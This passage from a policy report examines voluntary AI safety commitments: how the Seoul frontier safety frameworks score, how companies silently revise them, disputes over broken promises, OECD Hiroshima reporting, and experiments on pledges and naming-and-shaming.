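Some of the others may have failed to publish a policy because, like Inflection, they had stopped competing at the frontier. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. A company in that position has little reason to write a policy for frontier models, even if it has promised to.

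### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out most of what it had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the contents of the twelve frameworks, and several of the elements it counts correspond to the Seoul commitments.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 |
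| Security for model weights | 11 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 of 12 |

Only six companies had all five elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this stricter standard, six of the twenty signatories complied, rather than twelve. Even this is generous, because METR recorded only whether a framework contained each element, not how firm the promise was.

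The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories just after the February deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The grades are one campaign group's opinion, but more detailed work supports its complaint that the thresholds were vague.

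That work comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

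These scores are very low partly because the standard is demanding. Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, often by learning from accidents. It may be fairer to compare AI companies with what their peers have already done. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

The frameworks were especially weak at defining how much risk a company would accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on this, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. In Seoul the companies had agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, so they had not committed to checking internally whether staff followed the framework.

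Rankings depend heavily on what the graders choose to count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20, because Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail and made firmer promises. The AI Lab Watch scorecard gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5, because it also covered safety research and other conduct. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

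### How companies change their promises

Each of these grades applies to one version of a framework, but companies keep rewriting their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced two months after their paper came out.

Zhu measured how well companies tell readers about such changes, using 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and the accompanying changelogs and announcements. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and tracked 710 commitments across them, including those that first appeared in the newer version.

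A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes for which the answer is no. It comes in two forms:

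strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient rate = S ÷ M

M is the number of material changes. S is the number the account omits entirely. P is the number it announces only partly, for example by naming a group of commitments without indicating whether they became stronger or weaker.

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy when it moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. Its account of the changes fully identified 28, partly identified 31 and left out 27. The omission rate is 67 percent if partly identified changes count as omissions (the strict rate) and 31 percent if they do not (the lenient rate).

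Companies published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64 percent were silent under the strict standard and 30 percent under the lenient one. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, so this looks like a fairly clear breach of its promise to give reasons for changes.

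| Company and year | Earlier promise | Later promise | Did the company's account identify the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause scaling if safety measures fall behind | "Act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Use outside evaluators at its own discretion | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A threshold tied to a speed-up in AI progress, such as a doubling of 2020–2024 rates | The same threshold without a number or dates | Partly: it said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
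| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Partly: it mentioned "adjusting" the schedule |
| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Yes |

Zhu also found that 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. This leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as changes too, the share falls to just under half. The 75 percent figure also includes changes that made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, it would be 70 percent. It is unclear whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because nobody has weighed the new commitments against the lost ones.

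Under the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, so companies seem readier to advertise what they have tightened. Under the lenient standard the gap almost disappears, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies left out weakenings completely only slightly more often than strengthenings, but they were more likely to describe weakenings vaguely. The explanation need not be dishonesty, since the people who write a changelog may be proudest of what they have added.

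The largest doubt about these figures is about the coding. A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first round. Zhu individually checked 244 of the 710 results and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 found one error. Further rounds by Claude then disagreed with many of the codes, so Zhu re-examined 249 of them. This barely changed the strict rate, which had been 67 percent, but it cut the lenient rate from 53 percent to 30, which is a reason to treat the lenient rate with some caution.

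No other person coded the changes independently. Two more Claude models coded a sample of 50 and agreed well with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the company had announced the change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Using an Anthropic model to judge AI companies' accounts is also awkward, because 42 percent of the changes were Anthropic's own. Zhu published the data, so other researchers can repeat the work with human coders.

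The strict rate fell to 49 percent when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments. Nobody has measured silent revisions in other industries, so we cannot say whether AI companies are worse than banks or airlines.

A simple remedy is to publish marked-up copies that show every change, as Anthropic has done for five smaller revisions but not for version 3.0. California's law does not require companies to list each change, and the rate of silent revisions was no lower after it took effect.

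### Accusations of broken promises

Scorecards treat every promise as a box to tick, but individual disputes show how companies defend themselves when somebody says they have broken one.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual document describing its safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

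Both sides had reasonable arguments. In Seoul, Google had promised to be open about how it assessed risks and to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limits. But the text set no deadline for reporting on a model, and Google had called the March release experimental. Google published a safety report when it launched Gemini 3 that November. The letter may have contributed to this, but the EU's binding rules for general-purpose models had also come into force by then.

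The case against xAI is stronger. In February 2025 the company published a draft framework with numerical thresholds and said it would finish the document within three months, but it missed that deadline. Stelling and colleagues point out that in July it released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They add that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI published a report on Grok 4 in August, along with a final framework that no longer contained those thresholds.

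xAI could reply that a draft is not a promise. The final version also strengthened ten commitments and added seven, by Zhu's count, while it weakened or removed seventeen. But a company that passes a threshold and then drops it has made the threshold useless, whatever it improves elsewhere.

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 was more open and probably more important. Under version 2.2, the company had promised to pause training if a model became too capable for its security measures. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to delay development if Anthropic had a significant lead over its competitors and could not make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risks. The company said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable". It did not mention in its explanation that it had also stopped keeping a list of further capabilities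 that might need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic faced a prisoner's dilemma, since its rivals might not stop when it did, and other companies have responded to the problem in much the same way. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. In Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, and they made no exception for what competitors did.

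As sceptics of soft law would expect, companies rewrote their promises when competition made them harder to keep, before the promises forced anyone to stop. The Seoul text allowed this if companies explained why, and Anthropic explained its change at length.

More recently, a watchdog has been able to accuse a company of breaking the law as well as its promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of failing to publish promised risk assessments, which were supposed to cover dangers including humans losing control of a model. The accusation is not a finding by the state, but unlike a low grade on a scorecard, it could lead to a penalty.

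Companies also sometimes show restraint without having promised it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

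No international declaration required this delay. Anthropic's own framework may have contributed to it, since version 3.0 kept the idea of slowing down when the company is ahead. Still, within ten months the company withdrew a firm promise to pause and then chose to pause anyway. A scorecard covering only its written commitments would have included the withdrawal but not the pause.

### Companies that did not sign

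The researchers who scored the White House commitments did not look at companies that had made no promise.

The results contain a hint of selection. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The September group had only two months less to act, so the researchers suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 and published a report on its risks in March 2023, before it promised to do such things.

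Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, also scored higher than other companies. But all six members were among the seven companies that signed in July, so this is nearly the same finding again. Membership might have improved their conduct, or the members might just be large companies that were already building frontier models and had staff to write reports about them.

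There is slightly more evidence on the Seoul commitments. A company's home country predicts whether it published a framework better than its signature does, at least in this tiny group. Of the 20 signatories, 12 (60 percent) published one, but none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) did. Stelling and colleagues name two leading developers that neither signed nor published a framework, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and both are also Chinese. Comparing these two with all the signatories suggests that signing made a large difference, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of signing from that of home country.

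Alibaba and DeepSeek both joined a set of voluntary safety commitments that a Chinese industry body organised in December 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, even though it had not signed the Seoul commitments.

Publication dates are better evidence that the commitments had an effect. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before Seoul, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the summit, so the commitments did not cause these three to start. The other nine came later. Four rivals, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline. The deadline is the most plausible explanation for that timing.

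The Seoul promise almost certainly determined when those four companies published, and it probably led some of them to write a framework they would otherwise have delayed or never written. If it accounts for all nine later frameworks, it raised the publication rate by 45 percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the nine companies would have published anyway as the practice spread and the EU prepared its rules. Nobody has shown that the promise led any of the nine to test a model differently or hold one back.

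None of the scorecards shows whether promises changed what companies did or whether the companies that signed would have done the same anyway. This will be harder to establish for published frameworks now that the law requires many companies to write them, whether or not they signed. Researchers could do better with new promises if they recorded what companies were doing before the promises took effect. They could start now with the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. 유 (2026) reports in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House in the autumn of 2026, and that it extends safety checks to outside auditors and company boards. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know which of the six already had such auditors, and whether comparable companies that did not sign go on to hire them too.

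## Company reports and interviews under the Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7 governments wanted to monitor how developers applied the Hiroshima Code's eleven actions, and the OECD launched a reporting framework for this on 7 February 2025. The OECD gives every participating organisation the same questions and publishes the answers. Outsiders who score AI companies otherwise have to rely on whatever the companies choose to publish. Neither the OECD Principles nor the Bletchley Declaration came with regular reports from companies.

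### How organisations report

An organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if it is based in an OECD country, another country that has joined the OECD's AI Recommendation, or a member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. China meets none of these conditions, so developers such as DeepSeek cannot take part. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, that organisations based in thirteen member countries of the Hiroshima Friends Group were also ineligible. One of these countries was the United Arab Emirates, home of the company G42, which signed the Seoul commitments.

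The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven parts. Organisations answered most of them in their own words.

| Part | Questions | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How do you test whether a model is fit to leave development? |
| Managing risks and protecting information | 8 | Do you have a programme to detect insider threats? |
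| Openness about advanced AI systems | 5 | Do you publish reports on what your systems can and cannot do? |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | Do you keep records of how you dealt with incidents? |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 2 | Do you use watermarks or labels? |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | What do you invest in safety research? |
| Wider benefits | 4 | Do you help people understand AI? |

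The organisation fills in the form online, which the OECD estimates takes three to four hours, and confirms that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They publish each report in full without checking whether the answers are true.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to file again at least every twelve months. The only penalty is removal from the OECD's public list of participants, which the OECD can impose if an organisation misses this deadline, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. The OECD does not verify the answers, so someone else would usually have to discover the problem.

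### Who filed in the first round

Thirteen companies promised at the launch to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All of them did, although Amazon's report appeared only at the end of October.

Different studies give different totals for the first round because they stopped counting on different dates. The OECD had published 19 reports by the end of April 2025, 20 by the end of May and 24 by 18 November. A report from the Indian company Infosys brought the total to 25 on 29 December.

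Of the first 24 reports, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, but three had fewer than ten. The group included telephone companies, a consultancy and a preparatory school in South Korea, so it extended well beyond the frontier developers that most worried governments at Bletchley.

Five companies that had signed the Seoul commitments filed reports in this round: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral did not. The five that filed had all published safety frameworks, so they already had much of the material. This looks like another case of selection, in which the companies that found reporting easiest were the most likely to do it.

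Organisations that helped design the questionnaire did not reliably answer it. Seventeen sat on the task force that advised the OECD, and Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half had filed a report. This slightly overstates the failure to report, because the task force included a French testing laboratory and SaferAI, which have no frontier models to report on. But two other members, Meta and Mistral, had not filed even though they knew the questions well and had advanced models to describe.

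### What the filers gained

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a University of Tokyo working paper, provides the closest look inside the companies. It draws on interviews with eleven of the first nineteen filers. Seven were Japanese companies, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes each and were mostly with the people who had written the reports. The researchers promised interviewees anonymity and asked them to speak as individuals. Most of the interviewees then joined officials and academics at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025.

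The companies wrote their reports for different readers. Some wanted to show international bodies or regulators that they were responsible, while others wrote for business customers, shareholders or job-seeking students. Many interviewees also said the process helped inside the company, because answering the questions made departments talk to each other and work out who was responsible for what.

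The work needed to file a report varied between companies. Some could answer mostly by rearranging information they had already published, so filing probably changed little for them. Others had to collect new data and prepare new documents, which did change what they do, though writing a new document about testing does not mean a company has done any more testing.

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's September 2025 analysis of the first twenty reports, sorts the answers by theme and describes the practices reported. Developers of highly capable models, for example, reported thresholds that triggered extra safeguards. Larger companies were trying out watermarks and similar tools, but few organisations had adopted them. The finding about low adoption is more believable than the one about thresholds because it is less flattering to the companies that supplied the information.

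The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, also describes benefits that filers had not expected, such as clearer roles and better communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This agrees with the Tokyo interviews, but the two sources aren't fully independent, because both sets of researchers heard from many of the same companies. People who had spent weeks getting colleagues to help with a report also had some reason to call it worthwhile.

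The OECD's analysis of the company reports does not show that developers changed their practices, although the OECD (2025) announced on its release that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. The analysis covered one round of reports, all written by the companies themselves, and had no data from before the framework for comparison. Even if practices were improving, the Code might not be the cause. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the companies that filed reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they governed AI.

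Bogen and colleagues tried to include views from outside the organisations that filed reports. They read 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and collected 110 survey responses from researchers, campaigners, policymakers and companies. They found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample does not represent the AI industry. Researchers were the largest group. Even among these fairly specialised respondents, about half knew the framework only in outline.

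The survey included a question on whether completing the framework had encouraged filers to change their internal policies, which they could answer with yes, maybe or no. Bogen and colleagues do not report how many gave each answer. They conclude that reporting can help an organisation find gaps and bring scattered policies together, but they don't identify a company that tested a model differently as a result. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and are donors to Brookings, though the study states that donations did not influence its findings.

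### What readers can learn from the reports

Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out, which makes it hard to judge their conduct. For example, a company that says it uses outside experts to test high-risk models might do so before every release, might have done so once as a trial, or might have approved the policy but not yet hired anyone.

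The reports also contained few numbers. Companies described red-teaming programmes, but Bogen and colleagues rarely found error rates or test scores that would show how well the models withstood attack. This is partly because of the questionnaire. If the OECD asks whether an organisation has a privacy policy, the organisation can truthfully answer yes without giving any details.

Comparing companies was even harder. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Some wrote as AI developers and others as AI users, and several interviewees in Tokyo had been unsure which the OECD wanted.

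The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest and Anthropic's was 10 pages, but length is a poor guide to openness because a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. Links save time, but a company can later change the linked page, so a reader in 2027 may be unable to tell what the company claimed in 2025.

Bogen and colleagues noticed that some of the companies with the most staff and public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller ones. Developers of large models tended to point to documents they had already published and stayed vague about how their policies worked in practice. This is a problem for the scheme because the G7 created it mainly for these developers. Smaller firms treated the report partly as an advertisement.

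### Why filers objected to ranking

At the Tokyo meeting, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for judging the reports, together with a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly because they thought a simple score would ignore differences between industries and countries, penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part.

Scoring the reports could discourage honesty, because a company that admits its watermarks are easy to remove could score lower than one that merely says it uses watermarks. Companies would soon learn to write for the graders. Ema and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people make it their target. They propose treating the reports as "credit for transparency efforts" and leaving audits to other schemes.

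But companies also have a selfish reason to dislike rankings, because they might rank poorly. Bogen and colleagues point out that firms may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. They add, however, that if customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful developer gains little reputation from its report.

The OECD therefore has to choose between wide participation and pressure on companies. Rankings would help readers spot poor conduct and respond to it, for instance by buying from a competitor. However, filing is voluntary, so companies that expected to rank badly could stay out, and the ranking would then mainly cover companies with the least need to improve.

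One way to keep companies taking part is to reward them for it. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could take good reports into account when they award contracts, funding or partnerships. An interviewee in Tokyo thought that interest from shareholders would be a strong motive. A company might accept an unflattering comparison rather than withdraw if a government contract were at stake. Participation would then be much less voluntary, and the OECD would probably need to start checking the answers, because companies would have more to gain from exaggerating.

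### Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a revised framework, mainly to attract more organisations, particularly small and medium-sized firms. The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven parts but has 31 numbered questions, many with tick boxes and space for an explanation. Organisations first state whether they develop models, build applications on them or use AI systems, and the OECD marks which questions suit each role.

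Some of the new questions are more demanding. Organisations have to explain how they decide that a severe risk has become unreasonable, which the OECD links to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. They also have to describe who can approve a system's release and what evidence that person needs. Organisations that build or use AI agents, which can plan and act with some independence, must report how they control these agents, though they can answer that they have no such controls yet.

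The tick-boxes should make comparison easier. Anyone could count how many developers report using independent testers, which was hard with 24 essays. The other weaknesses mostly remain. Readers cannot tell from a ticked box whether the testers examined one model or all of them. Organisations can name the metrics they use without giving the results. The OECD rarely invites them to say whether a measure is only planned or in testing, though it does when it asks how they tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. It does not ask what an organisation has changed since its last report.

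By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports for the year, 31 of them on 2 October. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google filed again, and the Canadian developer Cohere filed for the first time. There was still no report from Meta or xAI.

When version 2.0 of the reporting framework came out, 57 organisations had said they would use it, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's communications ministry (総務省). By the end of November, only 21 of them had a report on the OECD's list. Amazon and Mistral were among those that did not. The organisations without reports have not exactly broken their pledges, because the OECD only encouraged them to file by 1 September, but the thirteen companies that pledged in 2025 were much quicker to file.

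Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round had reported again. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not submitted a new report in more than twelve months. Their old reports were still on the OECD's list, so missing the deadline had little consequence for them.

French organisations filed no reports in the first round and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, had the largest group of reporting organisations the year before. This pattern is some evidence that organisations are more likely to file when their own government encourages it, but not that this encouragement affects how anyone builds AI.

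### The risks that large companies leave out

For comparison, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines what large companies disclose about AI risks without being given a questionnaire. Its sample of 200 listed companies consists of the world's top 100 by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The study searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. A language model did the first round of coding, and people reviewed every result.

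Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Companies mentioned discrimination most often, followed by weapons and cyberattacks. None of the top 100 mentioned the risk that developers might race each other at the expense of safety, which experts in a related survey had rated among the most severe.

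The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals. The sample covered only listed companies, so it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which have written a good deal about that risk.

A company may have taken measures that it did not report, and the same caution applies to low scores on the White House commitments. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported some measure against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged a risk. They had hoped to match each measure to the risk it addressed, but the companies rarely gave enough detail.

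The Hiroshima questionnaire has the advantage of asking companies directly about dangerous capabilities, so they cannot simply leave the subject out. But the framework covers very few companies. Saeri and colleagues also describe it as self-attested and unverified. They want companies to report on a standard set of risks and state which measures address each one.

### What would count as evidence of a change

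A company's report is decent evidence that a policy exists, since employees could expose an invented one. It is much weaker evidence that staff follow the policy, though it can be useful later if a journalist or an employee finds that the company did something else. A single report gives no evidence about whether the company would have had the same policy without the Hiroshima Code.

Research on carbon emissions offers a better model. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of a British rule that made listed companies disclose their emissions in their annual reports. After the rule took effect, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. However, the rule was compulsory, and emissions are easier to measure than the care a developer takes with its models.

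A similar study of the Hiroshima framework would need figures for filers and for comparable organisations that did not file, from before and after the first group's reports. Suppose the share of filers using outside testers rose from 40 to 70 percent, while among the others it rose from 30 to 50 percent:

estimated effect = (70 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 10 percentage points

The filers improved by 30 points, but 20 of those points match the general trend. Even the remaining 10 might come from selection, if the organisations that filed were already planning to improve faster. Researchers would also need to check some answers against contracts or test records, because otherwise they might only be measuring a change in what companies say.

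Nobody collected such figures before February 2025, and companies may not have kept good enough records for anyone to reconstruct them. Researchers can now compare the 2025 and 2026 reports of the sixteen organisations that filed twice, but the new form makes changes in behaviour harder to identify. A company that ticks the box for independent testers in 2026 may have used them earlier without reporting it. The organisations that pledged to use version 2.0 but have never filed are a more promising group to study. There were about thirty at the end of November 2026, and researchers could still record what these organisations do before they write their first reports.

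## Experiments on pledges, shaming and compliance

Selection could distort even a before-and-after comparison of companies that filed Hiroshima reports with companies that did not. Researchers can remove this problem by randomly assigning who makes a promise or faces a review.

In the earlier example of twenty signatories and twenty other companies, selection accounted for 45 points of the 60-point gap in publishing safety frameworks. If a researcher had tossed a coin to decide which of the forty companies signed, the companies that would have published anyway would be spread fairly evenly between the two groups. The difference due to selection would be zero on average, so the gap between the groups would estimate the effect of signing.

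The groups can still differ by chance, especially when they are small. With 20 companies in each, luck alone could easily produce a 15-point gap, which is as large as the effect in the example. With 2,000 in each, luck would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points.

Researchers cannot randomly assign declarations to governments or AI companies, so they have randomised smaller things, such as whether players in a game grade one another's pledges or whether a survey mentions foreign criticism.

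### Grading pledges in a climate game

Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, each country sets its own emissions target and has its progress reviewed, but faces no penalty for missing the target. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether such a review makes people contribute more. They recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of five.

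Each student received five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, which they could keep or contribute to the group. Every contributed chip paid each of the five players €0.05. Contributions could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would cost each player €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Each chip beyond that lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, reaching zero at 100 chips.

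A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving up expensive red ones. Once the group had passed 50, the expected return on one more chip was:

each player's gain = €0.05 + (0.02 × €20) = €0.45

the group's gain = 5 × €0.45 = €2.25

A player who contributed a red chip therefore gave up €1 and got back 45 cents, while the group as a whole gained, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would finish with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything.

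The players first chose a group target, then pledged individual amounts, and then contributed in two rounds. Neither the targets nor the pledges were binding, and everyone saw everyone else's figures after each stage. Ten groups played without a review. In the other 29, the players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) and saw the average grades, which had no effect on anyone's payment.

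| When players graded one another | Group targets | Pledges | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the pledges | Higher | Probably higher | No clear change |
| Between the two rounds of contributions | No clear change | Probably higher | No clear change |
| After the last contribution | Higher | Probably higher | 19 percent higher, possibly by chance |

The review had a clearer effect on what players promised than on what they did. When it came straight after the pledges or at the end, it raised the targets that players proposed from about 79 chips to 92. The largest rise in contributions was from about 58 chips to 69, which cut the risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but a difference this large would turn up about 11 percent of the time even if the review did nothing. With only about ten groups playing each version, the experiment could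 also have missed a moderate effect.

Contributions rose most when the grading came after the last contribution, too late for a bad grade to change what anyone gave. If this rise was real, the players must have been responding to the prospect of a grade. The equivalent in AI governance would be a scorecard that companies know about well in advance.

The timing of the grades also affected which players got good ones. Straight after the pledges, players who had promised more got better grades, because the others had nothing else to judge them on. At the end, players who had pledged more got worse grades for the same contribution, because the others could see who had promised a lot and given little. When leaders praise one another's commitments at a summit, they are in the position of the players who graded early, since they can't yet see whether the commitments will be kept.

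Every group in the experiment made pledges, so Barrett and Dannenberg measured the effect of reviewing pledges but not the effect of making them. Groups with high pledges tended to contribute more, but this could be selection again, because generous players may pledge more and give more.

### Foreign criticism and public opinion

Foreign criticism might increase the political damage a government suffers for breaking a promise, if its own citizens notice. This is hard to test with historical cases because governments choose whom to criticise, based partly on the target's conduct and their relations with it. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, avoided this problem by randomly varying the criticism described in surveys of American adults.

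In Tingley and Tomz's main experiment, in autumn 2018, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. Some then read that the government had passed no new laws, and others that it had passed laws to cut emissions by 5 or 25 percent. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The researchers then asked everyone whether they approved of what the government had done.

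| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism from other countries reduced approval of the government mainly when it had kept part of its promise. Without criticism, a government that made a token cut would have gained only 9 points by doing everything it had pledged. It would have gained 31 points if other countries criticised it only when it fell short. Criticism made little difference when the government did nothing, probably because most people already disapproved.

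Criticism reduced approval of the 5 percent cut more among Democrats and Independents (24 points) than among Republicans (15 points). Whether the critics were American allies made little difference. In a later survey of 2,878 people, approval fell by 13 to 19 points whichever countries did the criticising.

A government could avoid much of the loss in approval by apologising. When people read that it had accepted the criticism and promised to do more, its approval fell by 8 points instead of 22. When it told other countries not to meddle, approval still fell by 16 points, and this reply backfired among Democrats. These figures are slightly less reliable because the people who read the replies took part in separate surveys. Tingley and Tomz did not test how long the public would keep accepting apologies if the government still failed to act.

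An earlier paper, *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019), comes closer to testing the effect of the promise itself. It reports survey experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of emissions limits if they read that their government had joined the Paris agreement, even though its targets were voluntary. A soft-law commitment can therefore change what citizens want from their government.

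These answers do not show that criticism would change policy. Tingley and Tomz showed the criticism to participants who might never have noticed it in the news. The participants also judged a single policy in an imaginary future, whereas voters judge politicians on many things.

### Posing as customers for anonymous companies

Researchers have also tested what real businesses do when they think nobody is watching. Criminals can hide money behind a shell company, which is a company with no real business, if nobody can trace its owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, recommends that countries make sure the authorities can find the real owners. Its recommendations are soft law, though many countries have written them into their own laws. In practice, the recommendations depend on the firms that set up shell companies, which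 are supposed to check their customers' identities.

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. The consultants requested a confidential company and asked which identity documents they would need. In 48 percent of replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any. This is better evidence of conduct than a company's own report, because the firms believed they were dealing with ordinary customers.

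*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 2,200 emails that the same project sent to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. It counted a firm as fully compliant if the firm asked for certified photo identification.

| Share of emails | Tax havens | OECD countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 33.5% | 46.6% | 55.5% |
| Firm asked for certified photo identification | 36.5% | About 13% | 9.6% |
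| Firm asked for no photo identification | 4.8% | 13.1% | 7.9% |

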